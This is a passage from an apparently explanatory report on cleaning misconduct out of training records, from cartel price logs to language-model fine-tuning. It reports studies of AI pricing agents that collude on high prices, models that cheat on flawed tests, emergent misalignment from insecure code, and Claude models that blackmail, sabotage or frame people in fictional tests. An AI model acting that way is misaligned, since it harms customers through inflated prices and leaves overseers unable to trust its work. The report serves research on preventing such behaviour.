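If only a few records are labelled as bad, SafeMIL or UNIQ may be suitable, again provided that the rest of the log includes good behaviour. The labels should cover each kind of misconduct, because examples of speeding alone won't teach a model to avoid running red lights. It may be better to use the labels to search for other tainted records first, since a firm that finds them can then choose any of the methods.

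When a situation arose only during the misconduct, the trainer needs to replace the recorded action rather than drop the record. In the six-row log, the trainer could drop the cartel row with a cost of 25, because a clean row has the same cost, and replace the prices in the other two cartel rows. If a doubtful target is the only record at a cost of 30, a flexible model will learn it even if it is given less weight, so the trainer would do better to look for more evidence.

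## Correcting rewards and the responses of others

Replacing a cartel price with its but-for target can be enough for imitation learning, because an imitator copies only the action. Offline reinforcement learning also uses the reward, which the cartel distorted too. In the earlier two-firm market, each firm has a unit cost of 30 and sells 70 − 3 × own price + 2 × rival's price. When both firms charge the competitive price of 40, each sells 30 units and earns 300. When both charge the cartel price of 50, each sells 20 units and earns 400. A learner that compares these rewards will prefer 50, but the comparison is misleading because the rival's price also changed between the two periods.

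| Own price | Profit in the log | Profit if the rival charges 50 | Profit if the rival charges 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | None recorded | 325 | 225 |
| 40 | 300 | 500 | 300 |
| 45 | None recorded | 525 | 225 |
| 50 | 400 | 400 | 0 |

A firm that charges 50 sells nothing if its rival charges 40, and it would earn more by undercutting if its rival charges 50, so 50 is not the best price in either case. It looks best in the log only because the two recorded profits come from different market conditions.

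Correcting only the price column leaves the record inconsistent. If the trainer changes the price from 50 to 40 but keeps the profit of 400, the row shows an outcome that neither rival would have produced, because a price of 40 earns 300 against the honest rival and 500 against the cartel member.

### When the mistake confirms itself

If only one firm trains on the log, it will soon discover the mistake, because its rival charges 40 and its own sales fall to zero. If both firms train on such logs, both may charge 50. Each will then earn the 400 it expected, and their new records will support the same choice.

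Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. Each firm is right about what happens at the prices it charges and never tests its beliefs about other prices. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) uses the idea to interpret high prices among Q-learning agents, which keep a table of the long-run profit they expect from each price in each situation. The researchers trained 1,024 pairs of agents in a simulated market, froze the tables and calculated each agent's most profitable response to its partner. That response would have raised profits by 17.5% on average, but the agents had stopped experimenting without finding it.

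Baek and colleagues prove a related result for firms that estimate demand only from their own prices and sales. In their model, every firm starts with a history of prices around the same average. If those prices varied very little and the firms keep updating for long enough, any starting average between the competitive and monopoly prices persists. A history of cartel prices can therefore keep prices high without a new agreement. Starting below the competitive price doesn't prevent high prices, because prices then climb to the monopoly level. More independent variation in the early prices brings the outcome closer to competition.

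The same flaw can affect a log with no tainted records. If two honest firms have the same costs, their prices always rise and fall together, and a firm that ignores its rival's price when estimating demand will underestimate the sales it would lose by raising its price alone. In the two-firm market, it would charge the cartel price of 50 at a cost of 30. Adding the rival's price to the estimate helps only if the two prices sometimes moved separately.

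### Recomputing the rewards

The most direct fix is to estimate what each price would have earned if rivals had behaved competitively. The trainer replaces the rival's price with its but-for target, uses a demand model to predict sales, and calculates the profit. Doing this for several prices gives the learner the last column of the table, where a price of 40 is best.

A related correction is for agents to also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, the economists John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that this brought prices down to the competitive level in simulations where agents cared only about current profit. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* explains that this "synchronous" learning uses economic theory to work out the profits the uncharged prices would have earned.

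In the two-firm market, such agents would undercut each other until prices reached 40. In a fixed log, however, the rival never responds. If the trainer corrects the profits but leaves the rival's price at 50, the learner will settle on a price of 43.3, where its predicted profit is 533.

The repair also depends on knowing how easily customers switch, which can't be estimated from a log of identical cartel prices. Suppose a firm actually loses three sales for each 1 it adds to its own price and gains two for each 1 its rival adds, but the trainer assumes it loses two and gains one. Even if the trainer correctly sets the rival's price to 40, the learner will charge 42.5 instead of 40. If the trainer assumes nine sales lost and eight gained, the learner will charge 36.7. Calculating both firms' prices from the same wrong assumptions would give 43.3 in the first case and 34 in the second, so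 a good estimate of the rival's honest price reduces the error.

Cartels may punish members who cut prices, which creates a further problem if the learner values future profits. Suppose a firm undercuts for one month and earns 533 instead of 400. The other firm then starts a price war, and both charge 40 for three months, each earning 300 a month instead of 400. The firm gains 133 from undercutting and loses 300 in the price war. A learner trained on these records will associate low prices with later losses, even if the trainer corrects the first month's profit. An honest rival would have had no cartel to defend, so the trainer has to correct the following months as well.

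### Hiding signals and adding constraints

Removing rivals' past prices from a model's inputs may not stop it from learning to keep prices high. Cartel members can't punish a price cut they don't notice, but high prices don't always depend on punishment. The firms in Baek and colleagues' model reach them without looking at rivals' prices at all. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) reports that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, still moved towards collusion when they had limited information about competitors' prices.

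Hiding the prices also removes information that an honest seller needs. If the rival in the two-firm market cuts its price to 34, the best honest reply is 38. A model that can't see the cut will keep charging 40.

Another repair is to add a constraint to the training. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) proposes CURB, which adds a penalty based on the theory of repeated games to the agent's learning rule. The paper gives a formal guarantee that collusion sustained by threats cannot remain a fixed point of the learning process. The guarantee doesn't cover a model that charges 50 simply because its log contains inflated profits, since no threat sustains that price.

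A simpler constraint is a price ceiling. But if the uncorrected rewards still favour high prices, the learner will charge the maximum allowed. The trainer needs a good but-for estimate to set the ceiling, and could use the same estimate to correct the rewards.

### When the acceptable price is rare or missing

Correct rewards may still not be enough if the log contains few examples of acceptable behaviour, which researchers call a coverage problem. Suppose the log has 100 sales at a cost of 30, 96 at a price of 50 and four at 40. The trainer has corrected the profit to 0 at a price of 50 and 300 at 40. A cautious offline method might exclude any price that appears less than a tenth as often as the most common one. It would then discard 40 before comparing the rewards, and would charge 50 even though the corrected profit at that price is zero.

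Other cautious methods subtract a penalty that is larger for rarer actions. In a simple version, the penalty is k ÷ √n, where n is the number of records with that price and k sets how cautious the method is.

| Price | Records | Corrected profit | Score with k = 500 | Score with k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 300 | 50 | −200 |
| 50 | 96 | 0 | −51 | −102 |

The learner chooses a price of 40 with the smaller penalty and the cartel price of 50 with the larger one. This follows from how the methods work, and nobody appears to have tested it on a log of misconduct.

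Replacing both the prices and the profits in the 96 tainted rows would make 40 the common price, and a cautious method would then stay close to that price. But the method would treat those rows as 96 independent observations even though they all depend on the same estimate of demand. A trainer could allow for this by counting the rows as fewer records when calculating the penalty.

### A method for correcting sequences

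The closest published method comes from research on fairness. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, correct the situations and rewards in a log to remove the effects of a protected attribute, then pass the corrected log to an ordinary offline learning method. Removing the effects of a period of misconduct would extend the method beyond what they propose.

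The main example is PowERED, a programme for patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, an algorithm gave each patient a short automated call, a longer recorded call or a 20-minute call with a counsellor, based partly on how much pain the patient reported. The researchers cite evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons. An algorithm could therefore give Hispanic patients less counselling even if it had no data on ethnicity.

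The paper extends counterfactual fairness to a series of decisions. Each week's treatment must be the same as if the patient belonged to another group but had received the same earlier treatments. The method relies on four assumptions:

- Once the recorded history is known, nothing unrecorded affects both the choice of treatment and what happens next.
- The next situation and reward depend only on the current situation, the treatment and the group.
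- The recorded history is enough to work out each patient's individual deviations from what the model predicts.
- Those deviations are simply added to the prediction, so they can carry over unchanged to another group.

An invented patient in group A shows how the correction works.

1. Fit a model that predicts next week's average pain score and reward from this week's score, the treatment and the group.
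2. In the first week, subtract the average score for the patient's own group and add the average for the other group. If group A averages 4, group B averages 5 and the patient reports 6, the patient's score as a member of group B would be 7.
3. In each later week, find how far the patient's score was from the prediction, then add that difference to the prediction for the patient's group B version. Suppose that after a short call the model predicts half of last week's score plus 1 for group A, and half plus 2 for group B. The predictions are 4 and 5.5. If the patient reports 4.5, the difference is 0.5, so the group B score is 6.
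4. Correct the reward in the same way, then average the two versions, weighting each by its group's share of patients.
5. Train on both pain scores (4.5 and 6), the treatment the patient received and the averaged reward.

In symbols, the third step is

ŝₜ(z′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, z) + μ(ŝₜ₋₁(z′), aₜ₋₁, z′)

where s is the recorded situation, a the treatment, z the patient's group, z′ the other group and μ the model's prediction. The gap between the two versions grows from 1 to 1.5 because part of the first week's difference carries over. The method therefore has to work through the weeks in order. Had the patient belonged to group B, the calculation would have produced the same pair of scores, so a policy that uses only the pair cannot treat the two versions differently.

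### Guarantees and results

Wang and colleagues prove that policies using only these corrected histories and past actions are counterfactually fair. If the environment follows the same rules over time, the best such policy needs only the current set of scores, so a trainer can use existing learning methods with little change.

Those proofs assume the corrected scores are exactly right. When the scores are estimates, the researchers put an upper limit on regret, the reward the learned policy loses compared with the best fair policy. The limit depends on errors in the corrected data, ordinary sampling error and error from stopping training early. A similar limit on unfairness shrinks as the first two errors shrink. Both limits require enough coverage, which the researchers measure with λ₀.

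If the learner recorded only which price the seller charged, λ₀ would be the share of the rarer price. That is 0.04 in the log with 96 sales at 50 and four at 40, and it would be 0.5 in an evenly divided log. The part of the regret limit due to sampling error is proportional to 1 ÷ λ₀, so it would be 12.5 times as large for the uneven log. The part due to errors in the corrected data grows even faster as λ₀ falls. If 40 never appeared, λ₀ would be zero and the guarantee would not apply.

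In simulations of up to 2,000 people over ten periods, the method's decisions were fairer than those of a policy that merely ignored the protected attribute, and they became fairer with more data. A policy that used the attribute earned the highest reward, so making decisions fairer meant giving up some reward.

The researchers also applied the method to 207 PowERED patients over 12 weeks. This table gives the share of decisions that would change if the patient's group changed.

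| Protected attribute | Policy that uses the attribute | Policy that ignores it | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 44% | 10% | 6% |
| Age | 59% | 10% | 8% |
| Sex | 61% | 8% | 7% |
| Ethnicity | 39% | 21% | 16% |

Most of the improvement came from leaving the attribute out, and correcting the data added a smaller gain. The researchers had to simulate how each patient would have fared in another group, so the percentages depend on that simulation. The estimated rewards were also close. When the protected attribute was education, the corrected policy scored 57.05 and random choice 56.61. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much reward a fair policy would lose in practice.

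### From patients to cartels

A trainer could apply the method to a price log by replacing the patient's group with a flag for misconduct. Keeping past actions fixed is useful here because the correction then estimates what a price of 50 would have earned without the cartel, which is zero in the two-firm market.

The trainer should, however, use only the clean version of both the situation and the reward, rather than average the clean and cartel versions of the reward. Averaging makes sense for patients because both groups are legitimate. If half the pricing records were tainted, averaging would give the same profits as a rival charging 45, and the learner would set a price of 41.7 instead of 40.

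The assumptions are also harder to defend. The method assumes that a patient's group never changes, but a seller can enter and leave a cartel. The trainer would have to treat the periods as separate runs and leave out the transition. PowERED satisfies the first assumption because an algorithm chose treatments from recorded information, but cartel members may have set prices using information from private meetings. If no honest seller ever charged 50 at a cost of 30, the clean records contain no direct evidence of what would have happened at that price.

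### Meeting new rivals

A model trained on tainted rewards may behave differently when its rivals change. Much of the evidence comes from simulations in which Q-learning agents learned to charge high prices together without training on any human log.

In *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2021), Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn trained pairs of agents separately and then matched agents from different pairs. On a scale where 0 means competitive profits and 1 means monopoly profits, the original pairs scored between 0.70 and 0.87. With new partners and no further learning, they scored about 0 on average. Each agent had learned to respond to its own partner and couldn't coordinate with a new one. Further learning restored much of the collusion, but took so long that the researchers thought it unlikely to be feasible in a real market.

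Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed the collapse in their larger experiment. When they rematched agents with learning switched off, the average score on a price-based scale fell from 0.669 to 0.134. In the two-firm market, that would be comparable to the price falling from 46.7 to 41.3.

In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) let rematched agents keep learning for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices change every 15 minutes. Each firm chose its agent's starting policy and learning speed. When the firms had equal costs, some combinations of choices that neither firm had reason to change scored about 50% to 70% on the profit scale. Collusion declined when agents started with pessimistic expectations about cooperation, and it did not persist when one firm had lower costs.

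Newer algorithms may coordinate faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* found that some pairs of algorithms learned to sustain high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with about a million in earlier work. With hourly price changes, 50,000 periods would still take nearly six years. The paper leaves rematching to future research.

Whether language models collude also depends on their partners. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), pairs of patient language-model agents began sustained collusion after 195 rounds on average, but a language-model agent matched with a pretrained Q-learning agent did not reach sustained collusion.

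It is unclear how far these results apply to real sellers. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) notes that Q-learning is the most common reinforcement learning method in this research. Baek and colleagues point out that Q-learning is complex and expensive to train, and that simpler pricing methods perform better.

A model trained on a human cartel's log may also be more likely than these agents to keep charging high prices when it meets new rivals. In another experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, agents that could see only their own previous price reached high prices in some markets, mainly those with higher costs, and those prices barely changed when the agents were rematched. The agents had learned simpler rules that did not depend on a particular partner. A model that has learned to charge 50 whenever its cost is 30 has a similarly simple rule. It would lose its customers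 to an honest rival, but two models trained separately on the same cartel's records could both charge 50 from the first day. This is an inference, but it is another reason not to rely on hiding rivals' prices.

### Experiments with colluders' records

No published experiment appears to have trained a pricing agent solely on logs from colluding firms and then measured what it charged. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) comes close. Its "newcomer" agent first collected 4,000 observations of a simulated market where a pretrained rival was already setting prices. It then learned from those records and from new experience, relying more on the latter when its profits fell.

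The newcomer learned to exploit the rival's fixed pricing rule when its reward counted only its own profit, but settled on a collusive outcome when the reward also counted the rival's profit. This supports correcting rewards as well as actions, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of the old records from that of the new experience.

Luo and colleagues put pricing histories in the prompt of a language model, GPT-5 mini. Without a history or any advice on strategy, the model charged the competitive price unless the game began at a collusive one. When the prompt included a history of play against a pretrained agent that was good at sustaining collusion, two copies of the model earned close to the maximum joint profit. The test lasted only 50 rounds, offered four prices and involved no training on the histories.

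A more direct experiment would generate a log from a simulated cartel and train one agent on the original rewards and another on corrected ones. Researchers could then pair each agent with an honest rival and with a copy of itself. Both pairings are necessary because an agent that charges 50 would fail against the honest rival but earn 400 against its copy, as predicted from the log.

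## What happens when language models are trained on records of misconduct

Researchers have come closer to this experiment with language models than with pricing agents. They fine-tune an existing model on examples of misconduct (that is, train it further on a small data set) and then test how it behaves. Each example pairs a written request, which serves as the recorded situation, with a reply, which serves as the recorded action. Most of the examples are artificial and none comes from a company's archive, but researchers have used them to test whether removing, diluting, marking or replacing bad records gets rid of the behaviour.

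### From insecure code to praising Nazis

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests where every reply contained insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. In a 2026 follow-up study, *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues reported that the affected models were 47.4% accurate on a test of truthfulness, lower than the original model.

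Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. In the original tests, fine-tuning on the same insecure code also had no such effect when the users had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a course on secure programming. The replies were identical in the two insecure sets, so the requests must have made the difference. Betley and colleagues suggested that a legitimate request explains the insecure code without assuming malice.

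Even harmless examples can cause emergent misalignment. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found a weaker form of it after training on replies that merely expressed odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect varied between test questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. The outcome therefore depends partly on the starting model.

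If business records have similar effects, a language model trained on a cartel's emails could learn other bad behaviour besides setting high prices. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### Diluting the bad examples

Honest records usually far outnumber tainted ones in a company's archive, but a model trained on both may still misbehave when a question resembles the tainted ones. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with a set of recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a mix with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers (ones that express harmful or deceitful aims) to ordinary questions. But it sometimes did when the researchers changed the questions to mention the sea or fishing. When a user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a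 road trip.

They also mixed Betley's insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and asked general questions, both without special instructions and with a coding prompt that told the model to format its answer as Python text.

| Model | Share of insecure code in training | Misaligned answers, no special instructions | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
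| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Cutting the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% reduced GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt by only about a tenth. On some questions, models trained on less insecure code gave more misaligned answers. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

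Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under the coding prompt, which was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

In these experiments, the misconduct persisted mainly in contexts that resembled the bad examples. In the six-row price log, costs were higher during the cartel. A model trained on a larger log with the same pattern might charge honest prices when the cost is 20 and cartel prices when it is 30. A trainer who tested it only at 20 would miss the cartel pricing.

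### What a filter can miss

Even removing every bad example, rather than diluting them, can fail if the filter checks only the final action. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) showed this with programming problems. Each problem had several test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by cheating with a special rule for the wrong case.

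1. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini an instruction to pass the tests even if it had to cheat. It cheated 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only honest ones, using another language model as a judge. They also checked by hand and removed two or three cheating answers that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They removed the instruction to cheat from the examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them.
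4. They tested the model on new problems of the same kind.

The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more than the original, although every answer in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, the model cheated less than before.

The likely cause is the reasoning before each answer, which still included thoughts about cheating after the filter had removed the cheating itself. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. In one example, the model considered working around the wrong tests before writing a correct program.

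The 146 examples can count as tainted records because the model had been told to cheat when it wrote them. A company's emails could have the same problem if a trainer deletes every email that quotes a cartel price but keeps one in which a salesperson considers what the other cartel members would accept and then quotes an honest price.

When the researchers trained other models on the same examples, GPT-4o cheated more, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before the training, cheated less. For every model, though, removing the instruction from the examples led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they did not train a model on the answers without the reasoning, which would test the cause more directly. They think this effect almost certainly does not explain why leading models game their tests.

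In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, in which researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. Another model, the student, trains on these numbers, which contain no mention of cats, and sometimes develops the same obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and opening replies with "Purrfect!" Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also showed it in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Another team later found it in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

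The 2026 paper attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on models with public weights because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. This makes it harder to tell whether LoRA also explains the results for GPT-4o.

Subliminal learning probably matters little for records written by people. Azarbal and colleagues expected it to be much weaker between different base models, and a salesperson differs from a language model far more than two language models differ from each other. Subliminal learning is a more realistic concern if a firm used a language model during the cartel and now wants to train the next version on its output, in which case deleting the suspicious messages might not be enough.

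### Marking the misconduct instead of removing it

A trainer can also keep the bad examples and mark them. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues tested this method, called conditional training, in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). The trainer puts one marker before acceptable text and another before unacceptable text. The model learns from both, and its operator then always runs it with the marker for acceptable text.

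Inoculation prompting uses an ordinary sentence instead of a marker. The trainer adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leaves it out when the model is in use. Tan and colleagues developed the method at about the same time as Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), and both papers have the main title *Inoculation Prompting*. Wichers and colleagues point out that conditional training needs labels that distinguish good outputs from bad ones, whereas inoculation needs only a description of the bad behaviour.

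In their simplest test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both habits. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. In another test, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish half included the same instruction, the model later answered in French.

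Wichers and colleagues tried four more practical cases. In one, they fine-tuned a small model, Qwen 2 7B, on programs that passed the visible test case by hard-coding its answer. With two of their four inoculation prompts, the model solved more problems after training than before, even though every training example was hard-coded this way. The model could probably still learn correct syntax and how to follow instructions from these examples, and discarding them would have lost this benefit.

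Another case resembles the omitted-variable problem in the price log. The researchers chose restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambience always had high scores and the rest had low ones. A model trained on them relied on ambience and did badly on reviews with the opposite pattern. Telling the model in a prompt during training that reviews about ambience score higher recovered most of the lost accuracy, if the prompt was well chosen.

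The experiment closest to training on real records of misconduct used about 24,000 replies that people had posted on Reddit, selected for being both persuasive and toxic. The inoculation prompts asked for a mean or harassing reply. Four of the five prompts made the model's later replies less toxic than ordinary training followed by a request to be nice. The replies also became slightly more persuasive.

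### How far the flag works like a dummy variable

Conditional training follows the same steps as the economists' dummy-variable approach, with the marker replacing the cartel flag, D. This comparison and the calculations that follow from it are inferences from the two literatures.

A language model can learn a different response to cost under each marker, so conditional training is closer to a regression with an interaction term than to one with a single dummy variable. Like that regression, the model has no "good" examples in the log to learn from at costs above 25.

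Inoculation prompting often puts the request on every training example, which would not work for a regression. If the log had only the three cartel rows, D would always be 1. The fitted line would be 14 + 1.2 × cost, and the data would not show how much of the 14 came from the cartel. A language model can do better because it has already learned something about what the request means before the training starts.

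A small model of prices at a cost of 30 shows why that helps:

price = g + f × D

Suppose that before training, g is 40, which is the honest price, and f is the amount the request already adds. Every training example includes the request and has a price of 50. Changing g or f by 1 has the same effect on the predicted price, so training in small steps changes both by the same amount until g + f = 50.

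| Amount the request adds before training | Predicted price with the request, before training | Price without the request, after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 45 |
| 6 | 46 | 42 |
| 10 | 50 | 40 |

If the examples contained no request, g would rise to 50. If the request already produces the cartel's price, training has nothing left to change and leaves the honest price as it was. Tan and colleagues explain their results similarly. They think the request makes the bad behaviour less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model more generally.

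Wichers and colleagues found evidence consistent with this. Prompts that produced more of the bad behaviour before training tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 across four tests. The check didn't work for Qwen 2, where no prompt produced any cheating before training, yet some still worked as inoculation. The table also overstates the effect of irrelevant requests. It suggests that a meaningless request would halve the overcharge, but Tan and colleagues' placebo prompt, which mentioned coding but not errors, did not prevent emergent misalignment.

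### What the flag has to describe

The single dummy variable in the price log captured most of the cartel's extra margin but missed some of its steeper response to cost. An inoculation prompt can also capture one part of the misconduct and miss another. Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to training examples of insecure code. Because the prompt described malice, it nearly eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code when the prompt was absent.

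The researchers in this experiment wanted to keep the narrow behaviour, but a firm that had taken part in a cartel would want to remove it. If the firm trained a model on its cartel records with an added request to be dishonest, the model might be honest in conversation but still charge 50 for something that cost 30. A request to charge the cartel's agreed price would describe the records better.

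Small changes in wording can also affect how well inoculation works. In a test of whether models flatter users by agreeing with wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt beginning "Behave as if" worked much better than the same prompt beginning "Respond as if". In two settings, they also saw signs that inoculation weakens with longer training.

Marking too many records may do little harm. When Wichers and colleagues added the requests to clean examples, the models did about as well on their tasks, although one became worse at following instructions in general. This is consistent with the advice to err towards a longer cartel period when the dates are uncertain. In one case, Tan and colleagues did without labels. Half of their examples contained both insecure code and a strange string of characters, and the other half contained neither. They added an instruction to every example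 saying that the assistant was evil only when it saw "an unusual token", which largely prevented the string from triggering misbehaviour later.

### When the flag switches itself back on

An economist can set the dummy to exactly zero, but this isn't possible with a language model, because its behaviour depends on everything in the prompt, including words that only resemble the training request. In the small model of prices, a prompt that half-resembled the request would act like D = 0.5 and give a price of 45, even if inoculation had kept the honest price at 40.

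Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for answers in an unusual format. After training without inoculation, the model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time when a question asked for that format.

The researchers then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training examples. In nine of ten training runs, this suppressed the model's tendency to call itself Hitler when later prompts contained no instruction. When the prompt included the training instruction, those nine models called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time. When told "When roleplaying, be funny!", some did so in up to 90% of replies, while others never did. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected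 characters brought the behaviour back at a substantial rate.

Models inoculated against insecure code had a similar weakness. They gave some misaligned answers when told to be direct and honest, although the same instruction had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1. The earlier finding about insecure code for teaching was also incomplete. When the test questions used a classroom setting like the one in training, GPT-4.1 trained on such code gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

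This should worry anyone who plans to add safety instructions later. If a firm inoculated its pricing model and then told it to ignore any agreement with competitors, the model might return to the cartel's prices. Nobody has shown this for pricing, but it would be easy to test.

Leakage is smaller when a model trains on text it wrote itself. In one of Dubiński and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 given the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time after training on its own replies and 21.6% after training on another model's. Including written reasoning in the examples also reduced leakage. However, a company's archive was written by other people and often records only their final decisions, so it often lacks both advantages.

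### Replacing bad examples with good ones that give reasons

Anthropic has had better results from training on good conduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model did so in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then fine-tuned it on different sets of examples.

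| Training examples | Approximate size | Misconduct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The AI resists similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The AI resists and explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The AI resists and explains its ethical reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| The AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on examples of the right action alone achieved little, even though a filter had confirmed that the AI resisted temptation in every one. The advice examples worked as well as a set 28 times larger, despite looking much less like the test. The quality of the advice examples mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing them, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

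To get better reasons in the temptation examples, the researchers added an instruction encouraging ethical conduct when the model wrote its replies, then removed the instruction before training. Azarbal and colleagues did the same with an instruction to cheat. In both experiments, the instruction affected the reasoning in the replies, and through it what the model learned, even though the training data didn't include the instruction.

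Researchers disagree on how widely such improvements spread. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, in December and for another Anthropic team, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found cases of this themselves. After training on temptations like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than later models with broader training.

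Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give more encouraging evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times as large. But all ten problems already had public benchmarks, whereas a model's character affects many situations that nobody has thought to measure. Overcharging is easy to measure if the trainer has good but-for targets, so it may be one of the easier kinds of misconduct to correct.

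Training a model on good explanations won't make up for rewarding it for misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to game its tests if the rewards encouraged it. A pricing model trained first on honest explanations and then on uncorrected cartel profits could still learn to charge 50.

For a price log, the trainer could add a short reason to each corrected row. This is an inference from experiments on ethical dilemmas, but it also makes sense because a corrected price alone can fit more than one rule. A target of 40 at a cost of 30 could mean that the seller adds 10 to cost or adds a third. At a cost of 60, these rules give prices of 70 and 80. The other targets in the six-row log favour the first rule, but real records are rarely so clear, and a written reason would make the intended rule explicit. The reason has to come from the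 evidence behind the target, such as the clean rows or prices in a nearby town. If a language model makes up a plausible reason afterwards, the trained model may learn a rule that no honest seller used.

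## Checking that the misconduct is gone

A model trained on corrected records can still overcharge, either because its targets were wrong or because it didn't learn them. An auditor should test the targets first, since a model that has learned bad targets perfectly will pass any test that compares it with them. No published procedure appears to cover both the targets and the model. The tests of the targets use ordinary statistical methods for a new purpose, while most of the tests of the model come from research on pricing algorithms.

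### Looking for an effect where there was none

A placebo test applies the estimation method to a period without misconduct, where it should find no overcharge. Suppose the auditor dates the start of the cartel one row early, so that the clean row with a cost of 25 and a price of 35 counts as tainted. The line fitted to the other two clean rows, price = 10 + cost, predicts a price of 35, so the estimated overcharge is 0 and the method passes. Comparing plain averages fails the test because the other two clean prices average 27.5, which gives an overcharge of 7.5 on an honest sale.

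A placebo test can also reveal a wrong date. If the trainer labelled the first cartel row clean, an auditor who treats it as tainted for the test will compare its price of 44 with a prediction of 35. An effect of 9 in a supposedly clean month is a good reason to recheck the documents.

With real prices the false overcharge will rarely be exactly zero, so the auditor needs to know how large it could be by chance. An auditor might have thirty clean rows, ten at each of the three costs, with honest prices that vary around the rule with a standard deviation of 2. If the auditor treats the ten rows at a cost of 25 as tainted, the false overcharge has a standard error of about 1.5, so a value between −3 and 3 could easily be chance. The test would catch the error of 7.5 from plain averages but could miss an error of 2, which is a fifth of the real overcharge at a cost of 30.

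The single-dummy regression also passes the placebo test in the six-row log, with a false overcharge of 0, but its targets for the real cartel rows are up to 1.5 too high. The error arises because the cartel responded more steeply to cost, which didn't happen in the clean rows. A placebo test can't detect a fault that appears only when the calculation includes the real tainted rows.

### Holding back clean records

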